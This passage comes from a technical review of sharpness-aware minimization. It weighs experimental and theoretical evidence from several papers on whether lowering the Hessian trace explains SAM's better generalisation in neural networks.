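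Other results from the same experiments fit the causal claim less well. Unnormalised SAM had a lower trace than ordinary SAM on all six datasets, yet its accuracy was lower on all six, by 0.1 to 0.5 points. These differences are similar in size to the variation between runs, but they are all in the same direction. On Caltech-256, SGD had the highest trace and the best accuracy, by almost two points.

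Increasing SAM's radius can also lower the trace while reducing accuracy. On one dataset, raising the radius from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered the trace from 3,159 to 3,028, but accuracy fell from 76.6% to 73.8%. A radius of 0.001 gave almost the same accuracy as 0.05 (73.6%), with a much higher trace of 4,920. The larger radius may have done other harm that outweighed the benefit of a lower trace, but even then the trace alone would be a poor guide to choosing the radius.

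The noise method also changes how closely the network fits its training data. SGD reached 100% training accuracy on aircraft and indoor scenes, while the noise method reached about 96%. Part of the noise method's advantage could therefore come from memorising less. Less memorisation cannot explain the results on retina scans, where both methods fitted every training image and the noise method still gained the most.

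The two-sided method uses the gradients at both w + U and w − U, where U is random noise. A one-sided method that uses only the gradient at w + U penalises the trace equally on average, but it improved on SGD by only 0.3 to 0.6 points on three datasets, compared with 1.4 to 4.9 for the two-sided method. When the one-sided method used two independent noise vectors per step to equalise computation, the two-sided method was still 3.6% more accurate on average. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a better estimate of the trace penalty, because the gradient at w − U cancels the random term HU in the gradient at w + U. But cancelling this term also makes each update less erratic, which could improve accuracy by itself.

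Tahmasebi and colleagues tested another trace penalty, Trace-SAM, which replaces SAM's uphill step with random steps. They trained ResNet-18 from scratch on datasets including SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They used four random seeds and trained on the full datasets, on a tenth of the data, and with 20% of the labels wrong.

| Training data | SGD | SAM | Trace-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.81% | 95.54% | 95.04% |
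| CIFAR-100 | 77.00% | 78.62% | 77.61% |
| SVHN | 96.06% | 96.45% | 96.37% |
| CIFAR-10, a tenth | 74.98% | 72.96% | 74.46% |
| CIFAR-100, a tenth | 37.64% | 36.87% | 37.50% |
| SVHN, a tenth | 89.89% | 89.80% | 89.90% |
| CIFAR-10, wrong labels | 82.78% | 85.42% | 87.20% |
| CIFAR-100, wrong labels | 64.16% | 66.12% | 65.29% |
| SVHN, wrong labels | 87.78% | 90.66% | 91.01% |

On the full datasets, Trace-SAM achieved about a third of SAM's gain on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and most of it on SVHN. It did better than SAM on two of the three datasets with wrong labels. With a tenth of the data, neither method clearly improved on SGD. These results show that targeting the trace is not enough to match SAM on clean data. But we cannot tell from accuracy alone which method reached the lower trace, so SAM's advantage there could come from a lower trace or from something else.

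### A network with the lowest possible trace can still fail

The strongest evidence against a general link comes from Wen, Li and Ma (2023), who also proved the theorem about single-example SAM. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* studies a task whose right answer is known exactly. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two, so the other numbers are irrelevant. In the experiments, d was 30 and the training set had 100 examples.

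They trained two-layer ReLU networks with single-example SAM (1-SAM) and a squared loss, which is close to the theorem's setting. Some networks had biases, adjustable numbers added to each hidden unit's input. Others had a simplified normalisation layer, either batch normalisation, which rescales each hidden unit's output by its typical size over the batch, or layer normalisation, which rescales all the hidden outputs for one example by their combined length. "Flattest" below means having the lowest Hessian trace of any network that fits the training data perfectly. This minimum trace is above zero.

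| Network | Do all the flattest fits generalise? | Does 1-SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Biases | No | No |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

In the network without biases, a low trace keeps the weights small in a way that limits what the network can memorise. The flattest fits have a test loss of at most order d/n, up to logarithmic factors, once the number of examples n is somewhat larger than d. With batch normalisation, the proof needs a specially structured training set, but 1-SAM succeeded without one. For each of the two relevant inputs, the first-layer weights had a combined size of about 42.5, compared with at most 5.65 for any irrelevant input.

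Adding biases makes it possible to memorise the training set at no cost in trace. Suppose one hidden unit is active for a given example, with output h and outgoing weight v. The network's output is vh, which must be +1 or −1. The squared length of the output's gradient is then

h² + 31v²

because the unit has 30 inputs and a bias, each contributing v². The lowest value compatible with vh = ±1 is 2√31 ≈ 11.1, at h ≈ 2.36 and v ≈ ±0.42. Wen and colleagues proved that spreading the work over several active units cannot lower this value. With the factor ½ in the squared loss, 11.1 is therefore the lowest possible trace.

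Two very different networks reach it:

- **Memorising network.** Each training example has its own hidden unit. The unit's incoming weights are h times the example's inputs, and its bias is −29h. For its own example it receives 30h − 29h = h. Any other input differs in at least one place, so the unit receives at most 28h − 29h = −h, and the ReLU outputs zero.
- **Generalising network.** Four hidden units cover the four sign combinations of the first two inputs. One of them, for example, computes h(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and is active only when both inputs are +1.

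The memorising network is right on its 100 training examples and outputs zero on the other billion or so possible inputs, while the generalising network is right on all of them. In both networks, exactly one unit is active on each training example, with the same h and v. The formula for the squared gradient does not include the incoming weights, so the trace is the same whether a unit is active on one input or a quarter of them. This construction fails without biases, because a unit that is inactive on an input x is then usually active on −x, and so is active on about half of all inputs.

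In the network with biases, 1-SAM reached a much lower trace than full-batch gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse, and its performance on new data started to decline after 4,000 epochs. The poor generalisation cannot be due to a failure to minimise the trace, which came close to the theoretical minimum wherever Wen and colleagues could calculate that minimum.

With layer normalisation, the memorising and generalising networks again share the lowest trace, but 1-SAM generalised almost perfectly. It still did when Wen and colleagues capped the size of the first layer's weights and biases, which stopped it from lowering the trace just by enlarging them. Since both solutions have the same trace, something else about the training must have led to the one that generalises.

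These results come from tiny networks on an artificial task, so they do not rule out that a lower trace helps image classifiers. But the existence of a flattest memorising network does not depend on the artificial labels. Wen and colleagues proved that one exists for ReLU networks of any depth with first-layer biases, as long as no training input is a weighted average of others. High-dimensional images probably satisfy this condition.

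### Flatness across collections of trained networks

A looser version of the causal claim is that flatter networks should usually have lower test error. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues tested this in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), using several collections of networks, most of them transformers. They mainly measured adaptive sharpness, which scales each weight's movement to the weight's size, and computed it on groups of 256 training examples. A positive rank correlation between sharpness and test error means that flatter networks tended to have lower error.

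| Networks | Number | What differed between them | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers trained on ImageNet | 56 | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout, learning rate | Near zero or negative |
| CLIP, fine-tuned on ImageNet | 72 | Learning rate, epochs, augmentation and others | No useful relationship |
| BERT, fine-tuned on sentence pairs | 50 | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
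| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 200 | Learning rate, SAM's radius, augmentation, Mixup | 0.30 or −0.36 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 200 | Same as above | Down to −0.68 |

CLIP is a model pretrained on images with captions. The two values for ResNet-18 are for sharpness measured with and without rescaling the network's outputs to a standard size. The rescaling corrects for the effect of confident predictions. The ImageNet transformers had test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, so the weak correlations there are not due to a lack of variation in test error.

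The CIFAR-10 experiments tested whether the earlier results could be explained by the transformer architecture, the size of ImageNet, or the fact that large networks often stop well short of a perfect fit. Andriushchenko and colleagues kept only networks with at most 1% training error and compared twelve definitions of sharpness, some of which average over random directions and are therefore closer to the trace. They found that none of the definitions reliably predicted test error.

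Sharpness tracked the learning rate much better than it tracked test error. Among CIFAR-10 networks with the same augmentation and Mixup settings, those trained with a higher learning rate had lower sharpness. Sharpness can therefore have a misleading correlation with test error when a high learning rate helps, as it often does for ResNets trained from scratch. For CLIP, a high learning rate destroys useful features from pretraining, which hurts performance on shifted data such as drawings of the ImageNet objects. The flatter CLIP networks therefore did consistently worse on three shifted versions of ImageNet.

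This evidence is weaker against SAM than it may look, because the collections mix networks whose training differed in many ways. Augmentation, for example, can change test error and sharpness separately. Among ResNets with the same augmentation and Mixup settings, sharpness had a strong positive correlation with test error, and this is the relevant comparison for switching from SGD to SAM with nothing else changed. But for vision transformers, the correlation was not strongly positive even within groups that shared these settings, although SAM's gains on transformers are among its largest.

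### Wrong labels and the early phase of training

When some training labels are wrong, the curvature at the end of training does not easily explain SAM's gains. Test accuracy peaks partway through training and then falls as the network memorises the wrong labels. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, therefore compared methods by their best test accuracy during training. They found that SAM's advantage persists in networks too small to fit all their training data, where there is no surface of perfect fits for training to drift along.

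SAM may improve generalisation by giving more weight to examples that the network already classifies well, most of which have correct labels. In a linear model with two classes, let z be the output multiplied by the label, so that z is large when the model confidently predicts the label. An example's gradient is proportional to σ(−z), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). When SAM computes its uphill step on a single example, the step lowers z by a constant C, the radius times the length of the input. With C = 1, the gradient grows by a factor of 2.5 for an example with z = 3, but by only 3% for one with z = −3, where the model confidently predicts the other class. Correctly labelled examples then dominate the updates for longer.

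To test whether this also explains SAM's effect in deep networks, Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels and no augmentation. Each example's gradient is a loss term, which contains this weighting, multiplied by the derivatives of the network's outputs. They applied SAM's uphill step to one of these factors at a time.

| Method | Best test accuracy |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.48% |
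| 1-SAM | 69.47% |
| Uphill step in the loss part only | 54.13% |
| Uphill step in the output derivatives only | 69.17% |
| SGD with a penalty on the last layer | 60.8% |

The reweighting also occurs in deep networks, but it accounts for less than two of the 17 points. Nearly all the gain comes from the output derivatives, which are the part that functional SAM keeps for language models.

In a two-layer linear network, Baek and colleagues showed that this part acts like a penalty on the size of the hidden activations and the last-layer weights. Smaller activations and weights keep the outputs small, so correct examples continue to influence the updates even after the network classifies them correctly. When some labels were incorrect, adding a similar penalty to SGD recovered about half of SAM's gain. With correct labels, the penalty added only about 1 point, compared with 8 for SAM, so it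 leaves most of SAM's gain in that setting unexplained.

This account is less of a rival to the trace than it first seems. In the two-layer linear network, the extra term in the update is a multiple of the gradient of

√(‖z‖² + ‖x‖²‖v‖²)

where x is the input, z now stands for the hidden activations and v for the last-layer weights. This expression is exactly the length of the output's gradient, and at a perfect fit with squared loss, the average of its square is the Hessian trace. Both explanations therefore involve the same quantity at different times. The results of Baek and colleagues suggest that SAM helps by keeping output gradients small early on, when errors remain and the trace at the final weights is irrelevant.

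### Which features the network learns

Other explanations concern which features the network learns. A network trained with SGD tends to rely on the easiest feature that predicts the label and neglect others. Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan (2024), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning*, trained networks on images with two predictive features, such as a bird and its background. They tested how well a linear classifier could predict each feature from the network's last hidden layer, using data in which the two features were unrelated. The table gives the classifier's error in per cent.

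| Data | Easy feature, SGD | Easy feature, SAM | Hard feature, SGD | Hard feature, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | 10.9 | 8.7 | 20.9 | 15.1 |
| Waterbirds | 11.7 | 7.8 | 21.8 | 19.7 |
| CIFAR and digits | 0.1 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 10.2 |
| Clothing and digits | 5.8 | 0.3 | 11.6 | 10.5 |

The uphill step lowers a feature's last-layer weight most when that feature already classifies the examples well. Suppose an easy feature has weight 2 and a hard one 0.5, and the step reduces the first to 1.5 while hardly changing the second. The hard feature's weight is then a third of the easy one's, up from a quarter, when SAM computes the gradient. The network therefore learns the hard feature faster, and examples that only the easy feature gets right contribute more to the gradient.

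Springer and colleagues tested both effects in a small model with a simple feature and a harder, spiral-shaped one, using a version of SAM that perturbs only the last layer. Adding either effect to ordinary training improved how well the model learned the spiral feature, and adding both matched SAM. The trace explanation mostly lacks causal evidence of this kind, though this evidence comes only from a toy problem. On the real datasets, SAM reduced ordinary test error by at most 0.6 points. Springer and colleagues offer their account as an explanation of SAM's gains on shifted data, compatible with explanations based on flatness.

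*Minor First, Major Last* (Moon, Si and Yun, 2026) points to a similar mechanism in a theoretical study of linear classifiers whose coefficients are products of L weights. With L = 1, SAM and gradient descent end at the same classifier. With L = 2, SAM relies on the less important inputs first and shifts to the more important ones as training proceeds or with larger starting weights.

A short calculation shows why. Take a single training example with input values μⱼ, and let both weights behind each coefficient be equal. Up to a common factor, the weights for input j then grow at the relative rate

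μⱼ − ρμⱼ²/N

where N is the length of the output's gradient. For inputs of 1 and 2, the rates are 0.6 and 0.4 when ρ/N = 0.4, so the smaller input leads. Once the weights have grown and ρ/N has fallen to 0.1, the rates are 0.9 and 1.6, and the larger input takes over. Moon and colleagues trace the effect to SAM's division by the gradient's length, which many analyses leave out. The effect is strongest while the weights are small, long before any drift along perfect fits could begin.

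*A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD* (Chang and Khanna, 2025) concludes almost the opposite, that SAM strengthens the preference for simple solutions. The two views may be compatible, because Chang and Khanna call a solution simple if many examples share the features it uses. A solution that uses a difficult feature found in every image is therefore simple, while one that memorises each image separately is not.

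Their central quantity, coherence, measures how much the curvature directions of different examples overlap. For a single-output model that fits the data perfectly under squared loss, coherence is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries |∇fᵢ·∇fⱼ|, divided by the largest squared gradient length. It ranges from 1, when no examples share a direction, to the number of examples. In Wen and colleagues' task, the memorising network has a coherence of 1, and the generalising network has about 14 if each of its four units serves 25 examples.

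Chang and Khanna argue that high coherence makes a solution more stable under SGD and especially under SAM. Their condition for SGD to leave a minimum is

η ≥ σ / (λ₁ √(n/B − 1))

where σ is now the coherence, λ₁ the top eigenvalue, n the number of examples and B the batch size. But the generalising network's top eigenvalue is also 14 times as high, about 1.6 compared with 0.11, so the condition gives the same limit for both networks. In its simplified form, SAM's condition is stricter only if the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is positive, and that eigenvalue is zero whenever the minimisers form a surface. The analysis also replaces the gradient's length with a constant, which removes the effect that Moon and colleagues consider decisive.

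Chang and Khanna conclude that SGD, and particularly SAM, is unlikely to reach the memorising solution when a simpler one exists. This is hard to reconcile with 1-SAM's failure on the same kind of data and the same architecture, a two-layer ReLU network with biases. Coherence distinguishes solutions that memorise from those that share features, but it does not yet explain which kind SAM finds.

### Perturbing only the normalisation layers

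If SAM improves accuracy by lowering the trace, a version that flattens less should improve accuracy less. Müller, Rolnick and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs*. A normalisation layer standardises its signals, then multiplies them by adjustable scales and adds adjustable shifts. These scales and shifts usually make up about 0.1% of a network's weights. Müller and colleagues restricted SAM's uphill step to them, then updated all the weights as usual. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with AdamW as the ordinary method for the transformers and SGD for the rest.

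| Network | Data | Ordinary training | SAM | SAM on normalisation weights only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 | 72.82 | 75.07 | 75.58 |
| ResNeXt | CIFAR-100 | 80.16 | 81.79 | 82.22 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-100 | 80.71 | 83.11 | 84.19 |
| Small vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | 64.37 | 66.58 | 69.13 |
| Tiny vision transformer | CIFAR-100 | 63.79 | 64.70 | 69.84 |

The restricted version was better in all five rows, and for the tiny transformer it raised the gain from 0.9 to 6.1 points. But with stronger augmentation, ResNet-56 did slightly worse with the restricted version (76.02%) than with ordinary SAM (76.33%), and on ImageNet the result depended on how the uphill step accounted for the weights' scale. Perturbing an equally small share of other weights did not work as well, so the benefit is specific to the normalisation layers.

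Müller and colleagues found that the restricted version only partly preserves SAM's reduction in sharpness. It is more accurate than ordinary SAM despite flattening less, which is hard to explain if overall flatness causes the improvement. One could reply that only some of the curvature matters, for example the curvature in the normalisation weights, and that ordinary SAM uses most of its fixed radius on other weights. This would fit the finding that leaving the normalisation weights out of the uphill step either lowered accuracy or required a larger radius. But the claim would then no longer be about the Hessian trace of the whole network.

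### Whether another measure of curvature is the right one

Where the trace fails to explain SAM's gains, another measure of curvature might. Omae and colleagues state that lowering the top eigenvalue matters more for generalisation than lowering the trace, but they do not test this. Eigen-SAM, which turns SAM's uphill step towards the top eigenvector, offers some support because it improved accuracy by up to 0.9 points. However, it lowered both the top eigenvalue and the trace, as did the noise method of Zhang and colleagues, so neither experiment separates the effects of the two.

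In the parity task of Wen and colleagues, the top eigenvalue is a worse guide to generalisation than the trace. With 100 examples and one output, the Hessian at a perfect fit has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, which must add up to at least 11.1, so the largest is at least 0.11. The memorising network reaches this minimum, while the generalising network's top eigenvalue is about 1.6. Both networks have the same trace, but selecting for a low top eigenvalue would favour the memorising network, which fails to generalise.

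The better measure can also depend on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a linear model whose coefficients are each a product of two weights. After a suitable rescaling, average-direction sharpness, which corresponds to the trace, depends on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Worst-direction sharpness, which corresponds to the top eigenvalue, depends on the largest absolute value. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) have a sum of 1 and a maximum of 1, while (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4) have a sum of 1.6 and a maximum of 0.4. The average measure is lower for the first set and suits problems where few inputs matter, while the worst-case measure is lower for the second and suits problems where many inputs matter equally.

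They also trained 200 such models on a problem where 90% of the true coefficients were zero. The rescaled trace had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, better than the ordinary trace. The rescaled top eigenvalue could rank the models in the opposite order. Choosing the right measure required knowing in advance that most of the true coefficients were zero, and nobody has comparable knowledge about photographs or text.

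Tahmasebi and colleagues proved that their family of penalties can represent any continuous function of the Hessian, so in principle it includes the right measure of sharpness if one exists. They tested penalties on the trace, the sum of squared eigenvalues and the determinant. On the full datasets, the three penalties were within half a point of each other, and SAM beat all of them. The differences were larger on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, where accuracy was 87.6% with the penalty on squared eigenvalues, 87.2% with the trace, 85.4% with SAM and 83.6% with the determinant.
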